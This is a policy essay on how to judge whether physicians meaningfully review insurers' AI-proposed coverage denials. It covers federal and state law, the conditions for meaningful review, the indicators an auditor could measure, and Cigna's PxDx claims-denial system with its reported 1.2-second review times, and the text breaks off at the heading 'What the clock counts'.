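# Measuring whether physicians meaningfully review AI-proposed insurance denials

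## How does an AI-proposed denial reach a physician, and what does the law ask of that physician?

Health insurers in the United States check whether the care a doctor orders is medically necessary before they pay for it. This check is called utilization review. It can take place before, during or after the care, and is called prior authorization when it takes place before. A decision to refuse or reduce coverage on medical grounds is called a denial, or an "adverse determination" in the statutes.

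Insurers have long used decision trees to generate approvals, and newer tools learn from past claims and predict how a request should be decided, according to *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from the health policy research organization KFF. Lawmakers have mostly responded by requiring that a clinician make the final decision to deny. But the file can look much the same whether the clinician studied the case carefully or signed whatever the software proposed.

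According to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026), Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, and three colleagues wrote in *Health Affairs* that they fear a lack of meaningful human review may be causing wrongful denials. A denial is wrongful if the plan's own coverage rules, applied to the full medical record, do not support it. The data needed to check whether this is happening are not public.

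### The route of one request

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a 78-year-old woman has had a hip replaced, and her surgeon wants her to spend three weeks in a skilled nursing facility before she goes home. She has a Medicare Advantage plan, so a private insurer provides her Medicare benefits. The hospital sends the plan a request with diagnosis codes, therapy notes and the surgeon's recommendation. Insurers usually cannot look at a patient's chart themselves, so they depend on the information in such requests, which non-clinical staff at the hospital or doctor's office often prepare.

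Software then turns the documents into data. Some of the most detailed public descriptions of this step come from insurers' answers to a survey by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state insurance regulators coordinate. In NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, one insurer says its vendor, Cohere, uses AI to convert faxes into structured data, split long documents into blocks of related text, and extract the clinical indications needed for the next step.

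That next step is a test for automatic approval, which can be rules-based or predictive. In the rules-based version, software compares the codes and extracted findings with the plan's written criteria, such as whether the patient needs skilled therapy every day. In the predictive version, a model trained on past requests that clinicians decided estimates the probability that the new request meets the standard of medical necessity. Cohere's model leads to an approval when that probability passes a preset threshold. Mello and her colleagues see a risk in this kind of training, because a model that learns from an insurer's past decisions will also learn their flaws.

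A request that passes is approved with no clinician involved. Otherwise, it goes to a person, often a nurse first, who can approve it or send it to a physician. The reviewer is the physician or other clinician who decides the case for the insurer.

The reviewer may also see the case partly through software. One insurer told the NAIC about a tool that extracts information from scanned records and displays it to help a clinician get through the case more efficiently; the clinician must still review and edit the output. Another was exploring models that summarize clinical notes. For a nursing-facility stay, software may also predict how many days the patient will need, which affects how much the plan approves at the start and when it stops paying. Mello and her colleagues point out that such tools rarely have data on the patient's support at home, so a widow who lives up three flights of stairs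 could get the same prediction as a woman whose daughter is a nurse next door.

If the reviewer denies the stay, the plan sends a letter with its reasons. Mello and her colleagues suggest that AI could help insurers meet the federal requirement to give specific reasons. The patient can then appeal. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a Medicare Advantage plan first reconsiders its own decision. After that, the case can go to an independent review entity, an administrative law judge, the Medicare Appeals Council and finally a court. Private plans have fewer levels of appeal. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the insurer must run an internal appeals process, and an independent review organization can then take up the case. An appeal to a body independent of the insurer is called an external review.

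### Why "the AI never denies" can be true

In July 2026 Wayne DeVeydt, the chief financial officer of UnitedHealth Group, told reporters that AI does not determine whether the company approves or denies care. Cigna and Aetna have said that they never use AI to deny care. In TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*, Stacie Sutter of Ensemble Health Partners, which handles billing for hospitals and doctors and so has a side in the dispute, called these statements technically true. She said that software does not issue the denial but does determine "which cases enter the denial risk pathway".

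Insurers themselves describe the same arrangement. One told the NAIC that its model was meant to approve a request automatically or send it to a human for normal review, "NOT to deny authorizations". Such a system does not issue denials, but every denial comes from the requests it sends to a person.

Suppose a plan receives 1,000 requests and its model approves 700, leaving 300 patients facing a possible denial. If the plan raises the threshold so that the model approves only 600, another 100 patients face a possible denial, even though no coverage rule has changed and no reviewer has become stricter. The reviewer also knows that each case has failed a test, unlike someone checking a random sample of requests. The term "AI-proposed denial" therefore has to cover both cases where software recommends a denial and cases it sends to a clinician because they did not qualify for automatic approval.

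The NAIC survey gives some idea of how common each is. Sixteen states ran it, with answers due in January 2025, and 84% of the 93 companies that responded said they use AI or machine learning for some purpose. That figure includes marketing and fraud detection, so it is little guide to denials. Of the 76 companies that sell individual major medical insurance, 52 were using, planning or exploring AI to review prior authorization requests for approval, and 29 already had it in production. Only nine were using, planning or exploring it for denial, with four in production. The NAIC's executive summary states that 12% of companies "use AI for denying prior authorizations", but the 12% is those nine, most of which were still doing research. The pattern is similar for employer coverage. Humphreys (2025), in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, counted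 47 companies for approval and seven for denial in the small-group market, and 45 and five in the large-group market.

Insurers reported these answers themselves, but the states had agreed not to use them to judge compliance with the law, so insurers had one less reason to shade them. Two gaps in the survey seem more serious. It did not cover Medicare Advantage, and it defined AI as systems that find patterns without explicit programming. That definition excludes software that applies fixed rules, such as a program that rejects a request for a missing code, even though such a rejection is no better for the patient.

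Another survey question covered the role AI plays in decisions across all of a company's operations. Of the 84 companies that answered, 57 said at least some of their algorithms suggest an answer to a human, who then decides. The survey does not show how many of those suggestions concern coverage.

### The insurers' case, and their pledge

There is a reasonable argument for using software to review requests. Most prior authorization requests deserve approval, and Medicare Advantage plans approved more than 93% of theirs from 2019 to 2023, according to Stanford Health Policy. If software can approve the obvious ones at once, patients wait less and reviewers have more time for the hard cases. Software can also catch an incomplete request before it is denied. Mello and her colleagues accept these points but object that insurers have not shared the information that would show the benefits are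 real.

In June 2025 a large group of insurers made public promises about prior authorization through their trade association, AHIP. From 2027 they are to answer at least 80% of electronic approvals in real time if the clinical documentation is complete. Medical Economics' *Insurance companies vow to fix prior authorization process again* gives AHIP's estimate that the commitments will affect 257 million Americans. On denials, AHIP (2025) said that medical professionals would "continue" to review all requests that plans do not approve for clinical reasons, and called this "a standard already in place". The American Medical Association (AMA) quotes slightly narrower wording, which specifies "a licensed and qualified clinician".

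By AHIP's own account, the pledge on review changes nothing, and neither wording requires the reviewer to be a physician. The National Health Law Program's *Voluntary Industry Prior Authorization Commitments* also objects that no standard requires plans to disclose who makes the decisions, so patients cannot know whether insurers are keeping the promise.

### What federal law requires

The most specific federal duty applies to the woman with the new hip and comes from 42 CFR 422.566(d), reproduced in FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 42. Public Health § 42.422.566 Organization determinations*. When a Medicare Advantage plan "expects to issue" a partly or fully adverse decision based on medical necessity, a physician or other appropriate health care professional must review it first. The reviewer needs a current, unrestricted license and enough expertise for the case, including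 knowledge of Medicare's coverage criteria.

Under this rule, the plan's duty to involve a clinician begins only after it has formed its expectation from an "initial review of the request". This wording is consistent with having software propose a denial and a physician confirm it afterwards.

In a letter to plans on February 6, 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs both programs, addressed what the software may base its proposal on. National Law Review's *CMS Issues Guidance on Usage of AI in Making Coverage Determinations* (2024) quotes CMS as saying that an algorithm may assist with a coverage decision, but the plan is responsible for making sure the algorithm complies with the rules. AAMC's *CMS Addresses Use of AI by Medicare Advantage Plans* quotes the guidance that an algorithm would not comply if it decided from a larger data set "instead of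 the individual patient's medical history", the physician's recommendations or the clinical notes. The guidance also covers the use of AI to set the length of a stay and to end care, according to *CMS Releases FAQs Clarifying 2024 Medicare Advantage Final Rule* from AHCA/NCAL, a nursing-facility association. A plan may use a predicted length of stay as an aid, but it may not stop paying for the facility on the prediction alone.

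Medicaid, the joint federal and state program for people with low incomes, has an older and simpler rule. Under 42 CFR 438.210(b)(3), when a managed care plan denies a service or authorizes less of it than the provider requested, "an individual" with appropriate expertise in the patient's needs must make the decision. As KFF notes, the rule does not mention AI, so any ban on automated denials would have to rest on the word "individual". States can add requirements through their contracts with the plans, for example by making them disclose their use of AI.

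Employer plans come under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act, or ERISA, which entitles members to a "full and fair" review of their claims. The Labor Department has not yet explained what that phrase means when AI is involved. Its claims regulation, 29 CFR 2560.503-1, requires the plan to consult a health care professional with suitable training when an appeal depends on medical judgment, but has no equivalent requirement for the first denial. The department has still taken enforcement action over first denials. In a recent case described by KFF, it accused a large claims administrator of denying claims automatically and in bulk, without looking at medical necessity in each one. The settlement set up a fund for the affected members. The automation in that case was not necessarily AI, so a promise that "the AI never denies" may not rule out automatic denials by other software.

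### What the states have added

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is the best-known state law. It bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues at hand, may make that decision. The statute goes further than the federal rule on who must review a Medicare Advantage denial, because it also requires the reviewer to review and consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the patient's individual circumstances.

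Texas, Arizona, Nebraska, Connecticut and Maryland also acted before 2026, and RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) lists seven more state laws this year. Six of the seven concern the decision to deny care. The other, in Illinois, covers claims that an insurer pays at a lower rate than the provider billed, but an older Illinois law already allows only a "clinical peer" to deny care as not medically necessary.

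| Law | In force from | Requirement for a denial |
|---|---|---|
| Washington SB 5395 | June 11, 2026 | Only a licensed physician or health professional may deny on medical necessity; AI may not be the sole means |
| Iowa HF 2635 | July 1, 2026 | AI may do the initial review; a qualified reviewer or clinical peer makes the final decision |
| Alabama SB 63 | October 1, 2026 | The decision must rest on the patient's own history and circumstances |
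| Colorado HB 1139 | January 1, 2027 | A qualified professional must review the denial before it goes out |
| Georgia SB 444 | January 1, 2027 | A clinical peer must participate in the review; software may not supersede the peer's judgment |
| Utah SB 319 | January 1, 2027 | The reviewer must use independent medical judgment |

Georgia enacted SB 444 on May 5, 2026, according to BillTrack50's *GA SB444* (2026). The text as passed, Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 444*, confirms the bill's number, which two published summaries report differently. RISE Health lists it as SB 444, while *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*, by Holland & Knight lawyers Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan (2026), lists it as SB 544.

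Both summaries also report that a licensed provider must review and approve a denial. This error matters more than the one about the number, because the statute requires less than approval. Software may not issue an adverse determination until a person or a review company conducts a utilization review "in which a clinical peer participates", and the next sentence of the act bars software from overriding the peer. The familiar rule that decisions may not rest "solely" on AI appears in the bill's preamble, not in its operative part. The sponsor, Senator Kay Kirkpatrick, a retired orthopedic surgeon, told WSB-TV that "there needs to be a human review of the information" before an insurer turns a patient down, but a clinical peer could probably participate, in the statute's sense, without reading much of that information.

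The state laws all have small differences of wording like this. If a clause only forbids AI from being the sole basis of a denial, almost any human contribution would satisfy it on a literal reading. A clause that reserves the decision for a clinician determines who must be named as making it. Utah's clause is the strictest. According to Silverboard and colleagues, it requires the reviewer's judgment to be separate from the AI's recommendation and not dictated by it. This condition concerns how the reviewer reached the decision, so it is also the hardest for a regulator to verify, and the clauses generally don't define what counts as a review. Several of the same laws require insurers to report on denials or on their use of AI.

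### Who falls outside state law

State insurance laws generally apply to state-regulated commercial insurance and Medicaid managed care. They do not apply to the woman with the new hip, whichever state she lives in, because federal rules govern her Medicare Advantage plan. She loses little protection as a result, since those rules already require a clinician to review the denial.

Her daughter may have less protection. If the daughter's employer pays for its workers' care out of its own funds and hires an insurer only to run the plan, the plan is self-insured, and ERISA exempts it from most state insurance law. KFF expects that ERISA would also preempt state AI laws that relate to claims review. Most workers with employer coverage are in self-insured plans. The clauses in the table guarantee them nothing, even when the company that handles their claims must follow those clauses for other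 customers in the same state.

Some of the state laws may not last. The Trump administration has asked Congress for national AI standards that would override "cumbersome" state laws, and a December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. The proposal to Congress would still let states enforce their general fraud and consumer-protection laws. It is not yet clear whether a rule about who may deny a nursing-facility stay would count as one of those general laws.

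## What would make a review meaningful?

Most of the state bills that Daniel Schwarcz has seen would require a human to sign off on any decision proposed by AI, but they do not specify what that means. Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, raised this objection in KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance* and added that people tend to become a little lazy over time and accept whatever the computer suggests. If a law requires only a signature, a regulator cannot tell when this has happened.

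In *Distributing Risk in an Age of AI*, Schwarcz (2026) argues that no institution has yet drawn the line between meaningful review and rubber-stamping. The federal rule for Medicare Advantage does not define the review it requires or explain how to assess compliance. CMS's later guidance ruled out only denials based solely on an algorithm. Schwarcz thinks that even 1.2 seconds of a physician's attention, the average ProPublica reported for one claims process at Cigna, might technically meet that standard.

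He also writes that no state physician-review statute specifies how long the reviewer must spend, what she must examine, or whether she is protected from retaliation if she disagrees with the software. He slightly overstates the second point, since California's SB 1120 lists what the reviewer must consider. Public Citizen's *Model State Law Regulating the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a template from a consumer advocacy group, has much the same list. But a reviewer could glance at every item and claim to have considered it, so his objection mostly holds.

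Schwarcz argues that meaningful review is "a quality of cognition, not of procedure". Regulators cannot see what a reviewer is thinking, so they have to rely on proxies, and he finds a flaw in each. A minimum review time encourages reviewers to watch the clock. Requiring them to open the full file does not ensure that they read it. A low override rate could mean that the software is accurate or that the reviewer has stopped disagreeing with it. And generative AI can write the reviewer's documentation. These are real measurement problems, but it is hard to judge how bad a proxy is without first deciding what it should measure.

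### Five conditions

Several recent papers on human oversight of AI, none of them about insurance, describe similar requirements for meaningful review. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that appear to keep humans in control but weaken that control in practice. It proposes checking whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and organizational protection to judge independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, has a similar list and adds that reviewers should form their own judgment before they see the machine's. Both lists cover what a reviewer needs, while *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) is more useful on the reviewer's job, which is to notice when the system is wrong and decide whether to override it.

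Put together and applied to insurance, these ideas suggest a definition. A review of an AI-proposed denial is meaningful if the reviewer:

1. has the information on which the decision depends (information);
2. is competent to judge that information (competence);
3. forms a judgment that does not simply follow from the proposal (independence);
4. has the authority and the time to depart from the proposal (freedom to disagree);
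5. would in fact decide differently if the proposal were wrong (responsiveness).

How much information a reviewer needs depends on the case. The woman with the new hip needs a reviewer who has her therapy notes and knows the plan's criteria for a nursing-facility stay. The competence a reviewer needs also depends on the question. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* sensibly sets the standard that the reviewer should be able to do the task without the machine.

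An independent reviewer can see the software's proposal and agree with it, but her judgment has to come from somewhere else. There is good evidence that this is difficult. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Green and Chen gave people pretrial case files, with or without an algorithmic risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, because they anchored on it. The same text mentions a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. Reviewing coverage is a different task from either of these, but the dermatology study suggests that even specialists working in their own field can be misled. Schwarcz points out that overriding the software also demands much more of a reviewer than agreeing with it, because she has to come up with reasons, take personal responsibility and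 often document the departure.

Reviewers who are formally free to disagree with an AI tool may not be free to do so in practice. In lawsuits over nH Predict, a tool that predicts how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital, plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealthcare or Humana used its predictions as practical limits on coverage. According to Schwarcz, one suit alleges that the insurer disciplined or dismissed employees who deviated from them. These are allegations rather than findings, but if they are true, the reviewers had formal authority that they could not safely use.

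Responsiveness concerns whether the reviewer's decision would change if the patient's record did, while the other four describe the circumstances of a review and how the reviewer approaches it. Suppose the software proposes to deny the nursing-facility stay. If the proposal stayed the same but the record were changed so that the plan's rules clearly supported the stay, a responsive reviewer would approve the stay. The table shows what three imaginary reviewers would do.

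| Reviewer | When the proposed denial is right | When the proposed denial is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Signs every proposal | Denies | Denies |
| Rejects every proposal | Approves | Approves |
| Responds to the record | Denies | Approves |

A reviewer who signs every proposed denial and one who responds to the record act differently only when the proposal is wrong, so a test of responsiveness has to include wrong proposals. It also has to include correct ones, because a reviewer who rejects every proposal would stop every wrongful denial without reviewing any of them.

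A similar thought experiment can test independence, with the record kept fixed and the proposal changed from denial to approval. If the reviewer's decision changes too, the proposal is determining it. Independence alone is not enough, because a reviewer who decided every case by tossing a coin would also be unaffected by the proposal.

No reviewer catches every error, so responsiveness is a matter of degree. One natural measure is the catch rate, the share of wrong AI-proposed denials that the reviewer stops, considered alongside the share of correct denials she rejects. It is a policy choice how high the catch rate must be for a review to count as meaningful, and none of these papers proposes a figure for insurers.

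Even if responsiveness is what ultimately matters, there are two reasons to keep the other conditions in the definition. First, a regulator can order an insurer to provide records, qualified staff and time, but nobody can order a reviewer to notice errors. Second, the conditions help explain failures, since the remedy for a low catch rate depends on whether reviewers lack the therapy notes or fear for their jobs.

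### Three hard cases

Suppose a plan excludes eyelid surgery done for appearance but covers it when a drooping lid blocks the patient's vision. In one request, the surgeon's note lists appearance as the only reason, and the vision test is normal. The software proposes a denial. An eye doctor takes 25 seconds to read the note, check the test result and deny the request.

This review is probably meaningful. The decision depended on two facts, and she looked at both. If the test had shown a blocked field of vision, she would have approved the surgery. Another doctor might sign the same denial in the same 25 seconds without looking at the test. His review would not be meaningful, even though his decision would be just as correct.

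Some exclusions don't raise a clinical question. MACPAC's *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), a chapter in a report to Congress by its Medicaid advisory commission, separates medical-necessity denials from administrative ones, where the plan doesn't cover the service, the provider is out of network, or the request is incomplete. Many laws on clinical review don't apply to administrative denials, so how an insurer labels a denial can determine whether a physician sees the case.

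A physician can spend a long time on a review without meaningfully evaluating the proposed denial. Suppose the software proposes to deny a nursing-facility stay, and a qualified physician spends 40 minutes on the file. He finds that the patient walked 50 feet on her third day after surgery and that her daughter lives nearby, and he cites both in a careful denial. He passes over a note that she fell twice at night and cannot manage stairs. He has the information, competence and time to review the case properly, but he reads the record for evidence to support a decision already made.

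Insurers have to give patients specific reasons for a denial, so collecting them is not suspicious in itself. The value of his review depends on whether anything in the record could have changed his mind. If he would have found some other ground for denial in a much stronger file, the 40 minutes made little difference to the patient, though his paperwork would still look better than the eye doctor's.

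The third reviewer is a specialist in rehabilitation after surgery who reads only a half-page, AI-written summary of the record. She thinks hard about it and is willing to disagree with the software. If the software has given too little weight to the two falls, she will catch the mistake, but only if the summary mentions them. Her review is responsive to errors in how the software weighs the facts she sees, but not to errors involving facts the summary omits.

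*Builder, Defender, Breaker* treats a person's independence from a machine as a property of the pair, which weakens as the person reads the machine's output and adopts its assumptions. Even a very independent-minded specialist will tend to make the same mistakes as the system if it both wrote the summary she reads and proposed the denial. If the summary omits a fact and she never sees it elsewhere, her expertise can't make up for the omission.

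### The wording regulators have tried

The clause on independent medical judgment in the Utah Legislature's *Health Insurance Preauthorization Amendments* (2026) is weaker than that phrase suggests, though it looked like the strictest of the new state clauses. The person who decides must either know the patient's condition or consult a specialist who does. That person must also exercise "independent medical judgment," "except as provided in" the clause about consulting a specialist. Read literally, the text exempts a reviewer who consults a specialist from the duty of independent judgment.

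The only remaining constraint on that reviewer is a ban on relying "solely on recommendations from any other source". According to National Law Review, this covers AI-generated recommendations, which seems right. But a reviewer could rely on the software almost entirely, add one small consideration of her own and still comply. For reviewers who know the condition themselves, Utah's wording addresses competence and independence, but not the time they need or the records they must read.

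MACPAC's June 2026 recommendations are based on the word "individual" in Medicaid's managed care rule. The commission wants CMS to clarify that a person with appropriate expertise must "review and authorize" every medical-necessity denial, including those proposed by automated systems, and that each denial must rest on an individualized determination. It also wants to extend the expertise requirement to fee-for-service Medicaid, where the state pays providers directly, because it has no equivalent federal rule.

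MACPAC reasons that reviewers can use their expertise to identify incorrect denials and "correct course". This assumes that reviewers are responsive, but elsewhere in the chapter MACPAC warns that risks may persist if they do not review thoroughly, or if the way a request is presented biases them toward agreeing with the software. The recommended wording does not specifically address either problem. MACPAC does not expect plans to change much, since the plans, vendors and states it interviewed said they already require human review. The guidance would help where no qualified person reviews denials, but it would do little about qualified reviewers who always agree with the software.

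The same question arose earlier under European and British data-protection law, though that law does not govern American insurers. It gives people safeguards against significant decisions made solely by automated means, so someone has to decide how much human involvement makes a decision no longer solely automated. The European Data Protection Board, which issues guidance on EU data-protection law, says that reviewers of automated decisions need the "appropriate authority and capability to change the decision", according to a post by Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). In another post, from 2019, the ICO said that reviewers must weigh up and interpret the system's recommendation and should not "routinely" apply it.

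The UK GDPR, the country's main data-protection law, now defines a decision as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision" (article 22A, quoted by the ICO). Under this definition, a decision with only a token signature is still solely automated, but the same signature may be enough to escape the American bans on denials based "solely" on AI. Colorado's new law tries to limit this loophole by requiring what the Colorado General Assembly calls "human review and approval" from a competent professional, but its effect still depends on what counts as a review.

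The ICO's own test is whether a person can have real influence over the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. This covers more of the five conditions than Utah's or MACPAC's wording. But a physician could meet this test without ever changing a decision, because it only measures the ability to do so. The older warning against routinely applying recommendations is closer to a test of behavior, but it has a different problem, because a reviewer should nearly always agree with software that is nearly always right.

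Better wording has not made practice consistent in Britain either. In March 2026, the ICO opened a consultation on updated guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*. An ICO draft impact assessment (2026) cites evidence that organizations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### Process, outcome and counterfactual indicators

Insurers and regulators could use three kinds of indicators. Process indicators record details of the review, such as how long the reviewer spent, which documents she opened and whether her specialty fitted the case. Outcome indicators record whether she followed the proposal, whether the patient appealed and whether the denial stood. Counterfactual indicators estimate what she would have decided if the proposal, or the record it was based on, had been different.

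Process indicators can show that a review lacked something it needed. If a case depends on the therapy notes and nobody opened them, the reviewer did not have the information needed to decide it. Process indicators are much weaker evidence that a review was good, because a physician who spent 40 minutes looking for reasons to confirm the denial would do well on nearly all of them.

Outcome indicators are closer to what patients care about, but they mostly describe how reviewers handled the proposals they received. When a proposal is right, a careful reviewer and one who just signs produce the same denial. Outcomes therefore provide information about a reviewer's responsiveness only when someone has independently established that the proposal was wrong. An appeal can establish this for one patient, but most denials may never be appealed. More overrides are also not always better. *Just AI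 Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight and recommends reading such figures alongside a qualitative review of cases.

Responsiveness concerns what a reviewer would do if the proposal were wrong, so only counterfactual evidence bears on it directly. A single ordinary case can't provide that evidence, because the reviewer decides it once, with one record and one proposal. An auditor has to create the comparison, for example by placing test cases with known answers among a reviewer's ordinary work, or by showing similar reviewers the same record with different proposals. The auditor can then estimate how a reviewer or group of reviewers behaves, but can't prove what would have happened in one patient's case.

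*Builder, Defender, Breaker* uses all three kinds in its list of indicators, including review time, override rates compared with the machine's measured error rate, and the share of planted faults that reviewers catch. It also proposes that reviewers record a judgment before seeing the machine's verdict, which would show how often the verdict changed their minds. This would be harder in utilization review, where a physician who sees only requests that failed automatic approval can guess the software's verdict before opening the file.

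These papers offer frameworks, but none tests insurance reviewers. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, notes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, but its experiment did not observe any reviewers' decisions. The case for counterfactual indicators therefore rests mainly on the logic of the table above, which does not show whether insurers could run such tests well.

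### Is a correct denial enough?

Focusing on wrong proposals arguably misses part of what makes a review meaningful. If a patient has a right to have a qualified person consider her case, the insurer violates that right when nobody does, even if the denial was correct. Schwarcz defends a view of this kind, drawing on psychological research that finds people value a fair process regardless of whether they win. He argues that a patient whose claim no human meaningfully considers has been "judged without being seen".

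Some law supports Schwarcz. Washington's highest court held in 1998 that a policyholder can sue over an insurer's bad-faith investigation even if the insurer was right to refuse coverage. Schwarcz also cites *Rosales-Mireles v. United States* (2018), in which the US Supreme Court held that a miscalculated sentencing range ordinarily calls for correction, although the judge may impose the same sentence again. But he acknowledges that only a handful of states allow a bad-faith claim based on process alone. Most require the policyholder to show that the coverage decision was wrong. People in employer plans governed by ERISA can't use state bad-faith law. They can recover the benefits they were due, but not damages for how the plan handled the claim.

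Schwarcz concedes that requiring human review could raise premiums, and that people working with AI often do worse than AI alone because they wrongly discount accurate outputs. A duty of review might therefore make some decisions procedurally fairer but less accurate. In utilization review, a physician who rejects a correct denial usually causes the plan to pay for care its rules do not cover. That expense falls on premiums more than on the patient, so the objection seems weaker here than it would be where reviewers could also turn approvals into denials.

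The two views have more in common than they first appear to. For Schwarcz, a patient has a "voice" only if somebody can understand the documents the patient submits and respond to them. A physician who would have signed the denial whatever the record contained has not heard the patient in this sense, so responsiveness matters on Schwarcz's account too.

The disagreement is about whether a correct denial still needed a meaningful review. Someone who cares only about wrongful denials can be reassured if reviewers catch most errors across thousands of cases. That would not satisfy a patient who has a right to have her own case considered, because the same reviewers could have left her file unopened. For her, the record of which documents the reviewer opened is direct evidence of whether the insurer respected that right, although it doesn't show how carefully anyone read them.

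## What can review time per case show?

Review time is the time a reviewer spends on one case. It became a public issue in March 2023, when the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of physician time in total.

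### The Cigna case

Cigna calls the system PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". The company keeps a list of the tests and treatments it will pay for with each diagnosis. Software compares the codes on a claim with the list. If they don't match, the claim goes to a medical director, one of the doctors Cigna employs as reviewers. Former employees told ProPublica that medical directors signed these denials in batches and never saw the patients' records. "We literally click and submit," said one former Cigna doctor, who said 50 claims took 10 seconds.

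PxDx reviews claims for care that patients have already received, so a denial leaves them with a bill rather than without treatment. It may not be AI in the usual sense, since it applies a fixed list. A Cigna spokesperson told KFF Health News that the company's denial process "is not powered by AI", and in its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The measurement problem is the same whatever the tool is called, because software selects the claims to deny and a doctor signs the denials.

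ProPublica took the 1.2-second figure from internal Cigna documents but did not show the calculation. One document was a spreadsheet of how many PxDx cases each medical director had handled. A 2024 follow-up, reposted by the physicians' group PNHP, adds that Cigna's dashboards for January and February 2022 listed a "handle time" for each task. Cigna said this was the average time its medical directors took to issue a decision. Debby Day, a former medical director, and others said it was the maximum they were supposed to take. The 1.2 seconds may be one of these handle times. If so, it could be a standard figure for the task rather than an average of 300,000 timed decisions. The former doctor's recollection implies 0.2 seconds per claim.

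In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides summarize their case, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure "inaccurate" but does not give its own.

The case counts allow a rougher check that needs no timer. According to ProPublica, one medical director rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Those months had 41 weekdays. If she had spent eight hours each weekday working only on PxDx, she would have averaged just under 10 seconds per claim. So if the counts are right, her average was very short even if the 1.2-second figure is wrong. Cigna did not respond to ProPublica's detailed questions about the counts.

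Cigna's main reply to ProPublica was that PxDx was created to "accelerate payment of claims for certain routine screenings" by automatically approving correctly coded claims. The company also said it was "incorrect" that doctors could reject claims without examining them. In the scheduling report, Cigna says its medical directors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim.

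The tool probably speeds up some payments, though ProPublica could not establish what share of claims it approves. Cigna's planning documents show that the company also used it to save money by denying claims. In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without review. It estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and it added the test.

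### The lawsuit

Patients sued Cigna in a California federal court in July 2023. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to payment. The court also found that three of the six plaintiffs could not challenge PxDx because Cigna had provided evidence that it never used the tool on their claims.

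Two claims survived. One is that Cigna breached its duty to members by letting software make a decision that their plans reserved for a medical director. The other relies on a California statute that allows only a licensed physician or another competent professional to deny care as not medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had complied with both requirements because doctors used PxDx to deny the insurance claims. The court rejected Cigna's reading of the plans, which would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

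Review time played a smaller part in the ruling. On the California claim, the court reasoned that, under the plaintiffs' allegations, doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request and so could not even oversee the algorithm. This suggests that a court may treat a very short review time as evidence about who really made a decision. The ruling does not establish that the figure is right, because the court had to assume at this stage that the plaintiffs' factual allegations were true.

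The case is still far from trial. One of the three plaintiffs still challenging PxDx dropped out in August 2026, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). By then Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the existing schedule set the trial for November 30, 2027, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Hoff (2026) reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that a group of Cigna members asked a California federal court on October 30, 2026, to approve a class of 3 million people. This is almost certainly the same case, since the plaintiffs' brief was due that week. A similar suit over PxDx, *Snyder v. Cigna*, is under way in Connecticut, and the two sets of lawyers are sharing depositions. The evidence they collect may show where the 1.2-second figure came from.

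### When the employer is timing the reviewer

Day, the former medical director, did a more demanding kind of review than PxDx. Nurses flagged cases for denial, and she decided them. She said she researched guidelines, read medical studies and went through patients' records, according to an extract of the 2024 article on beSpacific. She completed fewer cases than many of her peers. Some of them, she said, simply pasted in the nurse's wording. Day and another former medical director said people at Cigna called such quick decisions "click and close", according to Health Care Uncovered.

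Cigna sent more than 70 of its doctors a monthly dashboard that let them compare their case counts. Managed Healthcare Executive reports that Day says speed came to affect raises and bonuses, while Cigna says it did not use the scores to track individual doctors' work. Cigna's claim is hard to reconcile with a spreadsheet that tallied each doctor's cases. Shepherd writes in a ProPublica newsletter that Day's bosses eventually threatened to fire her if she did not raise her numbers. Newser reports that she retired in 2022 after Cigna put her on a performance improvement program. Cigna calls her a disgruntled former employee and denies that its policies are designed to encourage denials.

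Day has a grievance, but two other former medical directors agreed with her that the dashboard showed Cigna valued speed. If they are right, a short review time can be a sign that reviewers aren't free to disagree, because studying a file closely enough to find an error puts them behind their colleagues. Day's managers treated her slow reviews as poor performance, though a regulator might have seen them as a sign of care.

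The dashboards also show that at least one large insurer was already keeping some record of its doctors' speed in 2022. This weakens the possible objection that insurers would have to build new systems to collect review times. *A. 11048*, a bill in the New York State Assembly, would make insurers report the time reviewers spend on each denial.

### What the clock counts

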